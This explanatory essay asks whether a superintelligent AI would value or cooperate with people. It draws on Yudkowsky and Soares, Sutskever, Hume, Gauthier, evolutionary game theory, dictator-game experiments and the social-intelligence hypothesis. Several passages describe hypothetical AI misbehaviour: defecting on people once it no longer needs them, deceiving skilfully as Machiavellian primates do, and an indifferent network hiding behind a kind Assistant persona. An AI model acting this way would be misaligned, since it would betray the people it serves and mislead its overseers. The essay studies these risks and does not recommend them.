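# Would a powerful AI care about people? The case for indifference and the argument from social cognition

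## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one, and people disagree about how it would regard humans. Some expect it to be indifferent to them, while others expect a mind that understands people to value them, or at least to find good reasons to work with them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the first side. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that happens to love symmetry. Even if its odd notion of symmetry ranked humans very highly, it would take a remarkable coincidence for humans to rank *best*, and an AI that could rearrange matter at will would make whatever ranked best. A philosopher's essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) raises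 a similar worry about a superintelligence that is designed to be friendly but reasons its way to some higher purpose and concludes that people have no part in it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes the other side. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggested that an AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel, may be easier to build than one that cares about humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He cited human empathy for animals as evidence. He thinks this empathy arises because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he considers the efficient way to do it. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs and humans would be a tiny minority. Sutskever granted that care for sentient life might not be the best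 target.

The philosopher David Pearce goes much further. Qualia Computing's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) presents his view that a complete superintelligence would understand other minds by sharing their experiences, somewhat as people with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone else touched. Pearce argues that a being that feels your pain as its own can't wantonly cause it.

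### Two ways of not mattering

"Would a powerful AI care about us?" combines two questions. Moral inconsequence means that human welfare has no weight in what the AI ultimately wants. Practical inconsequence means that humans cannot help or hinder the AI enough to affect its plans. Either can be true without the other.

Being valued is different from being useful. A sheepdog is both when the farmer loves her and needs her to bring in the flock. The farmer may also love an old, blind sheepdog who can no longer work, and she is valued but not useful. A dairy cow is useful, but on many farms nobody values her beyond that, and the farmer pays the vet because a sick cow gives less milk. Ants under the site of a new barn are neither valued nor useful, which is why people who expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to us often compare humanity to ants.

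Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of cows, pointing out that if people were better at rearranging atoms, there would be many fewer cows, since few people would keep them for company. Being useful protects a party only while the use lasts, and only in the ways that serve that use. For example, a farmer benefits from having a vet treat a cow, but not from giving the cow a long retirement.

Being important to someone's plans can also be harmful, and so can being interesting. A fox matters to a farmer's plans and would be safer if it didn't, and collectors kill and pin the butterflies that interest them. Another page of the supplement, *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, considers the hope that an AI would keep people around to study. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds an AI could make would not be human. If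 it did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, they argue, the outcome would probably be horrible.

### The social-cognition argument

Social cognition is the set of abilities with which a creature understands, predicts and deals with other minds. The social-cognition argument claims that these abilities would lead a capable AI to value people or cooperate with them. Simple Heart, a personal blog, presents most of the steps in a commentary on Sutskever's interview. It argues that humans and other animals became intelligent by imagining what it is like to be the creatures around them, that no mind can model the world efficiently without doing the same, and that AI *will* therefore care about sentient beings as its intelligence develops. This is a stronger claim than any Sutskever made, since he thought only that an AI that cares about sentient beings might be easier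 to build, and added that somebody would still have to achieve it.

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Human intelligence grew out of life in groups.
2. A highly capable AI will also need to model people.
3. Modelling people well brings either concern for them or reasons to cooperate with them.
4. This lasts once the AI no longer needs them.

Premise 1 is a claim about the past that evolutionary theorists have developed since the 1960s. It gives the argument its one known case of an animal with both high intelligence and regard for others. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* draws a different lesson from the same past. It argues that we habitually assume a clever machine would want to take over because intelligence was key to social dominance among our often violent primate ancestors.

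Premise 2 concerns what an AI's work requires it to understand. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story that one of Anthropic's language models completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for his whole career. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model needed some grasp of what Linda believed, what David wanted, and what each of them was hiding or didn't know. An AI that negotiates contracts or teaches children needs the same kind of understanding of real people.

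Premise 3 allows for either concern for people or reasons to cooperate with them. Concern would end moral inconsequence. Reasons to cooperate would address only practical inconsequence, because they don't change what the AI ultimately wants and they depend on people being able to help or hinder it. For Premise 4 to hold, concern would have to survive whatever the AI later learns and any changes that its makers or the AI itself later make to it. Reasons to cooperate would have to remain even after machines do everything people were once useful for.

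### Understanding people and caring about them

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or feels, and it does not imply goodwill. The term goes back to a 1978 paper by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) defines it as the ability to ascribe mind to oneself and to others. The term has no settled meaning when applied to machines. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "ravine" between scientists and engineers over what would count and whether it matters how the ability arises in animals. It calls it tempting to imagine a machine that models people's beliefs efficiently without any of the emotions and motives behind that skill in humans.

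Empathic simulation is a way of using theory of mind in which you predict another mind by running your own mental processes as if you were in its place. Say you have to tell a colleague that a project is over. You might predict the reaction from what you know about the colleague, who hates surprises and took the last cancellation badly. Or you might imagine hearing the news yourself and see what you would feel. Only the second method is simulation, and Sutskever's remark about the shared circuit describes that method.

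Concern is wanting another's good for its own sake. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017) define it in nearly those words in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*. They distinguish it from pity and compassion, which require that someone is faring badly, whereas you can feel concern for a friend whose life is going very well.

A person can be good at theory of mind without being concerned for others. Suppose a good nurse and a confidence trickster meet the same elderly widower, and both notice within minutes that he is lonely, that he worries about money and is ashamed of worrying, and that he trusts anyone who sounds official. The nurse uses this to explain a treatment without frightening him, while the trickster, who may well have read him more accurately, uses it to empty his bank account. Persson and Savulescu accept the psychologist Paul Bloom's observation that good people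 share this kind of understanding with "successful con men, seducers, and torturers", and agree with him that it cannot motivate moral behaviour by itself. But they think vividly imagining someone's pain is different, because an imagined pain resembles a felt one and so gives us some motivation to relieve it. Much of the dispute over premise 3 is about whether empathic simulation tends to bring concern with it.

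The separation is easy to write down as mathematics. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built simple software agents that predict a partner's next move and then score each of their own possible actions by

$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

Each $G$ is an expected payoff with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Both terms depend on the prediction of the partner. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's payoff counts.

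Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, if an agent is certain its partner will cooperate, cooperating has a weighted value of 3 whatever $\lambda$ is, because both players get 3. Defecting has a weighted value of $5(1-\lambda)$, because the agent gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Cooperating therefore has the higher value only when $\lambda$ is above 0.4. At $\lambda = 0$, the agent does better by defecting whatever it predicts its partner will do, so more accurate prediction doesn't change which choice is better.

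In repeated games, even a purely selfish player may cooperate to avoid retaliation. But when Albarracin and colleagues let agents in repeated games learn about their opponents while keeping $\lambda$ at zero, cooperation did not materially increase. Because the experimenters set $\lambda$ by hand, their games could not test whether understanding others would raise $\lambda$ in a mind that grows up learning about them.

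Nobody can determine $\lambda$ for a person or a large AI model just by watching what it does. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) faced this problem in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of how AI models treat one another. They wanted to measure regard for another's welfare for its own sake, whether or not the other is useful. In one test, a model is running jobs on a shared computing queue when a second agent arrives and finds no room. If the first model gives up some of its places, it may be showing regard for the newcomer, but it may just as well be pursuing some larger goal. Cassel and colleagues therefore claim to measure only *apparent* regard.

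They also point out that philosophers disagree about what is good for a person. On some theories it is having good experiences, and on others it is getting what one wants. An AI that really cared about people, but took their good to be good experiences, might keep them contented against their wishes. Sutskever voiced a related worry in the interview, that people might dislike the results if a powerful enough system pursued only one aim, even a sensible one such as caring for sentient beings.

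Writers in this literature use "empathy" in different senses. Bloom uses it to mean feeling what you believe another person feels. Persson and Savulescu think this is a mistake, because when you empathise with someone who has hit their thumb with a hammer, you imagine the pain but your own thumb doesn't hurt. Albarracin and colleagues list understanding, shared feeling and concern as separable components of empathy, then call $\lambda$ the "empathy parameter", although it stands for concern alone. So if one author writes that a capable AI would have empathy and another denies it, they may not disagree.

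### World models, rewards and the making of a language model

A world model is an agent's learned representation of how things are and what will happen next. A chess player's includes a sense of where an exchange of queens will lead, and a shopkeeper's includes a sense of which customers will come back after a price rise. Other people are part of the world, so theory of mind is part of a good world model. A world model contains no preferences. The framework that Albarracin and colleagues use represents the consequences of actions and the agent's preferences with separate sets of numbers.

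A reward function tells a learning agent how good an outcome was. In classical reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trying actions and receiving scores, someone defines the function beforehand, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. Points in a video game are a typical example. In animals, evolution defined the reward function, and Sutskever finds part of how it did so mysterious. A pleasant smell comes from a chemical, so evolution could connect a sensor for it to the brain's reward system. But people also care very reliably about their good standing with others, which no sensor detects.

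A learned reward model is an agent's own estimate of how rewarding a situation will be, generalised from experience. If a restaurant you have never tried looks like one you loved, this estimate draws you to it before you have had any pleasure from the food. Agents apply such estimates to situations they haven't experienced, sometimes wrongly. How far the estimates generalise matters for premise 3, because an agent that has learned to expect something bad from its own injuries might or might not expect the same from somebody else's.

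Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, get their abilities in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers train a neural network on human text to predict the next token, a word-sized piece of text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) estimates that this takes hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages, archives and code. Much of that text is by or about people, which is how the model that wrote David's lukewarm reference learned about office rivalry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the network learns to simulate a cast of characters, including heroes, villains and philosophers.

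The second stage, post-training, trains the model to favour one character, the helpful Assistant. Developers first continue the next-token training on a smaller set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Then they train the model with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, which gives any answer $y$ to any prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. When a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the reward can come from that check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) contrasts this method with scores learned from human judgments. In its April 2026 account of GPT-5.5, OpenAI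 wrote that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer.

Engineers call the scoring network a "reward model", which is confusing because it does the job of a reward function: it scores the language model's answers from outside. A learned reward model, in the sense given above, would be the language model's own expectation of what will score well. The score reflects which answer an annotator preferred, which can differ from what is good for the annotator.

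This way of building an AI also makes it unclear whose concern for people is in question. Marks and colleagues describe two opposed pictures. In one, the underlying network has its own purposes and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the other, the network has no purposes and is like an operating system running a simulation, with the Assistant like a person inside it. Marks and colleagues don't know how completely the second picture describes current systems. If it is right, any concern for people in the system is the Assistant's. If the first is right, the Assistant could be kind while the underlying network is indifferent to human welfare.

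## From Hume to game theory: when the strong have reason to cooperate with the weak

An AI with no concern for people might still treat them well if it gained something by doing so. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume asked when the strong gain by treating the weak well, and answered with a thought experiment that philosophers still argue about.

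Hume holds that justice, by which he mostly means respecting property and keeping promises, exists only because it is useful. To show this, he considers whether it would survive in different circumstances. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would have thought of property. If people cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves, nobody would need to hold anyone else to a promise. Hume also thinks people do no wrong when, after a shipwreck, they seize whatever will keep them afloat without asking whose it was.

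Then he imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us suffer for provoking them. The laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, he says, but justice would not restrain us at all. They could own nothing that we wanted: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". In ordinary society, you and I leave each other's fields alone, and each of us gains from the other's restraint. The weak creatures can't harm us, so we gain nothing from their restraint and have no reason to restrain ourselves in return.

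These creatures pose almost no threat, so only the compassion of the strong protects them. Hume assumes that the strong have some compassion, but his own examples suggest that it cannot always be relied on. He writes that animals are plainly in this position. Europeans were so impressed by their superiority to the native peoples of the Americas that they imagined those peoples were in it too, and threw off the restraints "of justice, and even of humanity". Women in many nations could not own property either, but Hume thinks they can usually win over individual men and so break up the alliance against them. A group that would lose to the strong acting together may do much better when the strong are divided.

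### Bargains between unequals

Contractarians hold that moral rules are the ones self-interested people would agree to because each does better with the rules than without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* treats David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) as the most complete modern version. Gauthier's bargainers need not care about one another's welfare. They can all gain from cooperation, but each would gain more by cheating while the others kept their word. Gauthier argues that each does better by becoming the sort of person who keeps agreements with others of the same sort, because such people can trust one another.

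The terms of the agreement depend on what each party could get without it. Suppose two parties can produce 10 units together. If neither can produce anything alone, they split the product equally. If the stronger party can produce 6 alone and the weaker still nothing, the stronger will reject anything below 6, so the weaker can get at most 4, while the stronger can get at most 10. Under Gauthier's rule, the parties choose the split that minimizes the largest concession, measured as the fraction of its possible gain that a party gives up. Here the stronger party gets 8 and the weaker 2, so each gives up half of a possible gain of 4. If the stronger party could produce all 10 alone, cooperation would produce no gain to divide.

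Gauthier adapts a safeguard from John Locke that bars anyone from bargaining with an advantage gained by making others worse off. This stops the strong from robbing the weak and then negotiating. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, differences in natural ability would be enough to bring domination back. The bargain also excludes anyone who can neither contribute to what cooperation produces nor threaten to disrupt it, a group that seems to include some severely disabled people and all animals.

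Many philosophers think this shows that the theory is wrong about justice. Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) is the best-known statement of that view. She thinks social contract theories fail for three groups: people with physical or mental impairments, people in other countries, and non-human animals (The Hedgehog Review, 2007). She also criticizes John Rawls, the most influential contract theorist of the last century, whose bargainers are much more moral than Gauthier's. She objects that even Rawls imagines a contract between parties of roughly equal power and resources, an idea he took from Hume (Don Dunstan Foundation, 2018). Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, finds the same tension in Rawls, who bases people's claims to justice on their being persons but also accepts Hume's condition that they be equal in ability.

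Nussbaum's alternative starts from the dignity and needs of each person. She argues that people live together out of love, compassion and a desire for justice as well as for advantage. She cites American law on the schooling of disabled children as evidence that these motives can change what a society does. She is replying to Hume about what we owe the weak, and she doesn't contradict him about what self-interest will provide. She says that if we include people with severe mental disabilities, it can't be because we expect to profit. Both rely on motives other than gain to protect the powerless, though they differ over whether to call that protection justice or humanity.

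Some contractarians think the theory can extend further. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that it can require decent treatment for many animals. One way is for someone else to bargain on an animal's behalf. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Rosko has nothing to offer Jane, but Bob does. But Rosko's standing lasts only as long as someone with bargaining power cares about him. To be protected from a superintelligence in this way, people would need a third party that cared about them and that the superintelligence needed.

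### Relatives, reciprocators and reputations

Biologists met a similar puzzle. An animal that helps another pays a cost, so natural selection should weed out helping unless the benefit somehow returns to the genes behind it. In 1964 William Hamilton showed how it returns through relatives. A gene for helping can spread when

$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly the extra chance that the recipient carries the same gene by descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose an act costs the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three. For a sibling, $rB$ is 1.5 and selection favours the act. For a cousin it is 0.375 and selection opposes it. The rule says nothing about strength, which is why it can explain extreme generosity to the helpless, such as a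 mother's care for a newborn. But an AI has no genes in common with anyone, so this route gives it no reason to help people.

In 1971, Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated animals could evolve to help each other through what he called reciprocal altruism. In his example, a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a rescuer runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning with him. If they never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing by taking the risk. But if the roles are later reversed and the favour is returned, each has exchanged a one-half chance of death for about one-tenth. Selection can favour such exchanges where the same individuals meet often and can withhold help from those who don't return it. Trivers saw that a strict dominance hierarchy hinders these exchanges, because the subordinate has little to offer that the dominant animal couldn't take.

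Trivers also suggested that gratitude, sympathy and guilt evolved in humans because they helped people manage these exchanges. If so, these feelings exist because they were advantageous, but someone can still help a stranger out of sympathy without thinking about what they might get in return.

Reputation can replace direct repayment. If I help you, someone who saw it may help me later. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this in 1998. In the simplest version, helping can persist when the chance of knowing another person's record is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, people need to know the record of more than a quarter of those they meet. Reputation can protect a weak party who can't retaliate if the stronger one needs others' good opinion and those others care how it treats the weak. Farmers may refuse to lend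 a plough to someone known for cheating other farmers, but they will still lend one to someone known for eating lambs, because they don't object to that.

Animals also choose their partners. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, known as their clients. Redouan Bshary found that they serve clients that range widely and can visit other cleaners before clients whose small territories contain only one cleaner. Being able to go elsewhere gives a client some power, even if it couldn't win a fight.

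### The repeated game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested reciprocity in computer tournaments and published the results in 1980. He invited specialists to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another, 200 rounds to a match, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Albarracin and colleagues later used. Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. The winner was the simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Sixty-two programs entered a second tournament, many of them written to exploit what people had learned from the first, and Tit for Tat won again. It never outscored a partner within a match, but it earned the most total points because it led so many partners to cooperate steadily.

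Every player in these tournaments could hurt its partner exactly as much as its partner could hurt it. To see how much depends on this, take a harsher strategy than Tit for Tat, permanent retaliation, which never cooperates again after a single defection. Let $\delta$ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the player is impatient or if the relationship may end soon. A player facing permanent retaliation can cooperate for ever and get 3 a round, or defect now for 5 and get 1 a round from then on. Cooperation is at least as good if

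$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

A player who defects gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. With $\delta$ at 0.5, those later losses have a present value of exactly 2 points.

Now make one party stronger. Perhaps it can replace its partner, or do most of the work itself, so that after retaliation it still keeps $P$ points a round instead of 1. Its threshold becomes

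$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-P}$$

If the stronger party keeps 2, the threshold rises to 2/3. If it keeps 3, the threshold rises to 1, so it would cooperate only if it cared about the distant future as much as today and was certain that the relationship would never end. Otherwise cooperation fails, because the stronger party now gets 3 a round whether its partner cooperates or not, so it gains by taking the 5. The weaker party's threshold is still 0.5, but being as willing to cooperate and as trustworthy as before doesn't help it.

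Strength can also increase the gain from a single betrayal. If $P$ is 1 again but the stronger party could seize 21 points at once by defecting, the threshold is $(21-3)/(21-1)$, or 0.9. A very capable AI might both gain more from one defection and lose less afterwards. Any remaining gains from trade with people would lower the threshold, because the AI would lose them by defecting.

Selfish players have less reason to cooperate when they know when the relationship will end. If both parties know which round will be the last, a selfish player defects in it, because no retaliation can follow. Since selfish players will defect in the last round whatever happens in the round before, they have no reason to cooperate in that earlier round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. An AI that could foresee when it would stop needing people might therefore have little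 selfish reason to cooperate even while it still needed them.

A high enough $\delta$ lets cooperation sustain itself but doesn't guarantee that it will start. If both players always defect, neither has a reason to change alone.

### Sharing with those who can never pay

In *Strategic Justice* (2019), Peter Vanderschraaf tried to show that repeated interaction can give the weak more protection. *Sharing with the vulnerable* (Eriksson 2022) describes his model, in which players meet in pairs each round and one of them, the provider, produces a good. An active partner can reject the share he is offered and destroy the good, but an inactive partner, who may be ill, for example, can only accept. Roles change at random, and everyone is inactive some of the time. A provider who gives an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty, after which providers give him nothing and active partners destroy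 whatever he produces.

Under these rules, everyone benefits from sharing equally, even with a partner who is helpless at that moment, because everyone expects to be helpless at some point. The result is fairly robust. Even a provider who only meets inactive partners does better under universal sharing if she is inactive herself more than about 29% of the time.

Eriksson objects that the healthy could do better still. If they can tell who will *always* be inactive, they can exclude those people and share the same good among fewer. Punishment could prevent this, since with the right punishments selfish players will keep up almost any practice. But Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why selfish players would set up punishments that make them all worse off. Eriksson also considers the suggestion that dependent people repay others with love. He finds the prospect ugly because the dependent person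 would have to keep the provider feeling loved in order to eat, and the provider could mistreat her without losing anything.

The objection seems right to me as a matter of plain arithmetic, and it matters more for a superintelligence than for healthy people.

Healthy people have a reason to support a rule of sharing with the helpless, because they know they may fall ill and will grow old. A superintelligence that expected to stay far stronger than people would not have that reason, though one that feared meeting something stronger than itself might.

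### Giving when nothing can come back

People do give to those who can neither repay nor punish them. The standard evidence comes from the dictator game, in which an experimenter gives one person some money and lets that person decide how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 versions of the experiment from 129 papers, dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. Where Engel had data on individuals, about 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

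Critics reply that the laboratory setting produces the generosity. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both students in each pair $5 and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 to share or keep. In this ordinary version, 71% of dictators gave something. When List also allowed them to take $1 from the other student, only 35% gave anything, and when they could take up to $5, only 10% did. If dictators cared only about the other student's income, adding an option they could ignore should not have stopped them giving. List suggests that people judge what counts as decent behaviour by the options available, so keeping everything seems less mean when they could also have taken the other student's money.

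Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of letting dictators take. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann rechecked the meta-analysis in 2014 and found it robust except on this point, where their results agreed with List's.

List's last version is the closest to Hume's thought experiment. Both students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, and the dictator could then take up to $5 of the other's earnings. Only 6% of the 47 dictators gave anything, and 13 took something. The other 34 left the stranger's earnings alone, though the stranger couldn't have stopped them, and this restraint may matter more to the weak than generosity.

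Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer went further and ran the game outside the laboratory. Robert Kurzban's *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes how, at bus stops in Las Vegas, a man who said he was late for the airport gave people $20 in casino chips while a second man stood nearby on the phone. He also told some of them that they could split the chips with the second man however they liked. None of the 60 people who didn't know they were in an experiment gave the second man any chips. In their abstract, which Decision Science News reprints, Winking and Mizer conclude that experiments may greatly inflate how often people behave generously.

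Other field evidence points the other way. *From the lab to the field* (Stoop, 2014) also ran a dictator game on people who didn't know they were in one, and found them as generous as students in a laboratory. People also still give when the sums are larger. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people deciding how much of a possible prize to donate gave a smaller share as the prize grew, but still gave about 20% of €1,000. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023) followed 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from wealthy donors. On average, they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited others. Much of that could have gone to friends and family, who may return a favour, so the nearly $1,700 that went to charity is a better measure of giving without expecting a return.

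The Las Vegas result shows that people don't reliably share windfalls with whoever is standing nearby. But Stoop's subjects were also unaware that they were in an experiment, and they gave anyway, so not all giving is an artefact of being studied. People do care about those who can do nothing for them, but how much they care varies and depends heavily on what they think the situation calls for.

Strategy can't explain that regard at the moment of giving, though it may have helped shape the feelings behind it over many generations. An AI without such feelings would have reason to treat people fairly only while it had something to lose by not doing so: their work, the goodwill of others who cared about them, or help it might one day need. As an AI becomes more capable, it tends to have less need for people's work, and it could come to have less need for the goodwill and help too. An AI with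 nothing left to lose would be in the same position towards people as Hume's readers were towards his imaginary creatures, and whether it treated people gently would depend on whether it cared about them.

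## From 1966: the theory that human intelligence evolved for social life

Biologists still dispute premise 1 of the social-cognition argument, that human intelligence grew out of life in groups. Even if it is true, it explains only why people are intelligent, not why they care about others.

The primatologist Alison Jolly proposed the idea in 1966 after studying lemurs in Madagascar. Lemurs are much worse than monkeys at handling objects and learning about them, but some lemurs live in troops that resemble those of monkeys. Since primates could evidently have a social life without a monkey's intelligence, Jolly concluded that social life probably came first and that intelligence evolved within it.

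The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view before he knew of Jolly's paper. *The social function of intellect* (1976) starts from a puzzle. Apes do well on difficult reasoning tests in the laboratory, but Humphrey had never heard of a wild ape using its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. The gorillas he had watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and they did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying one another.

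Humphrey argued that apes need their intelligence to deal with other apes. On this view, Robinson Crusoe's life became difficult when Man Friday arrived, because he then had to deal with another person. An ape that wants to change a companion's behaviour has to guess how the companion will respond, while the companion makes similar guesses about it. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which a player thinks ahead through the possible moves and replies.

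Humphrey also explained why this process might keep making animals cleverer, and he called it an evolutionary "ratchet". Young apes need years among experienced elders to learn what to eat and how to get it, so the group contains animals of all ages with conflicting interests. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if outwitting them brings more offspring, any inherited improvement in outwitting others spreads, and the next generation faces cleverer rivals.

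The ratchet does not make animals kinder. Humphrey noted that a good chess player plays only to win, whereas sympathy usually tempers the selfishness of social animals. He used the word for a tendency to identify with a partner and so adopt the partner's goals to some extent. He thought sympathy was probably useful in its own right but admitted that nobody had yet thought its role through. From the start, then, Humphrey treated intelligence and something close to concern as separate traits, and he described sympathy as a constraint on social thinking rather than a product of it.

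### The Machiavellian reading

In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten edited a book on the theory, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They had been collecting reports of primates deceiving one another, some from their own work on baboons in South Africa. In one case a young baboon came upon an adult female who had just dug up a nutritious root. He looked around and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother ran up and chased the female away, and he ate the root. He may only have learned that screaming near food helps him get it, without any idea what his mother would believe.

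The theory has a cooperative reading, in which brains grew because animals that worked well together had more offspring, and a Machiavellian one, in which the advantage went to animals that manipulated others and saw through manipulation. Theory of mind is useful in both cases, but the Machiavellian reading also implies that primates with bigger brains should deceive more. Byrne and Nadia Corp tested this in 2004 on 18 species. After adjusting for how closely researchers had studied each species, they found more reports of deception in species with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

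If human intelligence evolved for manipulation, its origin gives us reason to expect that a socially intelligent AI would deceive well, but not that it would care about anyone. For premise 1 to support the social-cognition argument, something closer to the cooperative reading must be true.

### Measuring brains and groups

The theory became much better known after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar quantified it. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he compared social and ecological explanations for the large brains of primates. His measure was the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Group size rose with this ratio, while the ecological variables he tried showed no such relationship. Dunbar proposed that a brain can keep track of only so many changing relationships, so the neocortex limits how large a group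 can grow before it breaks up.

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, extended the result to people. Across 36 genera of primates, the neocortex ratio $C$ accounted for 76% of the variation in average group size $N$. The line that best fitted the data was

$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389\,\log_{10} C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \approx 1.24 \times C^{3.389}$$

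Doubling the ratio therefore multiplies the expected group size by more than ten. The human neocortex takes up about 1,006 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres, which gives a ratio of 4.1 and a predicted group size of 147.8. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the popular idea that a person can keep up about 150 relationships.

The human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate, so the prediction depends on extending the line well beyond the data. Dunbar acknowledged this and gave 95% confidence limits of roughly 100 and 231. He then looked for human groups of the predicted size. In nine small-scale societies with good census figures, villages and clans averaged 148 people. But these societies also had camps of 30 to 50 people and tribes of 500 to 2,500. Because Dunbar could compare his prediction with several levels of group, a match at one of them is weaker evidence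 than it looks.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more species and with statistics that account for similarities between related species. One method gave an average human group size of 69 to 109 people, depending on the brain measure, with 95% intervals running from about 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals running from about 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size this way.

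That is reason to reject the number, but brain size and group size could still be related in other primates. Several later studies found this relationship and several did not, and Lindenfors and colleagues point out that most of them reused the same brain measurements. Even a firm correlation would not establish the cause, since large brains that evolved for some other reason might allow animals to live in larger groups.

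### Children and apes

Brain volume is only an indirect measure of what an animal can do. Humphrey had asked for a laboratory test of social skill and suggested that the animal's partner could be a computer-controlled robot. In 2007 a team that included Michael Tomasello, a psychologist then at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig, published a large comparison of social and physical skills that used human partners.

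*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same set of tests. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved copying a solution they had been shown, using another person's cues to find a hidden reward, following a gaze and working out what someone was trying and failing to do.

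| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

On the physical tasks, the children only matched the chimpanzees, who did better at using a tool and adding quantities. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues explain the pattern with the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Small children are already unusually good at learning from other people, which is how they acquire language, mathematics and most of the other abilities that later separate them from apes. A child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of those abilities.

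The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected in 2008 that the comparison favoured the children. A human ran every test, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. A parent also sat with each child. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The objection makes the size of the social gap uncertain, but it does less to explain why the children had no lead over chimpanzees on the physical tasks.

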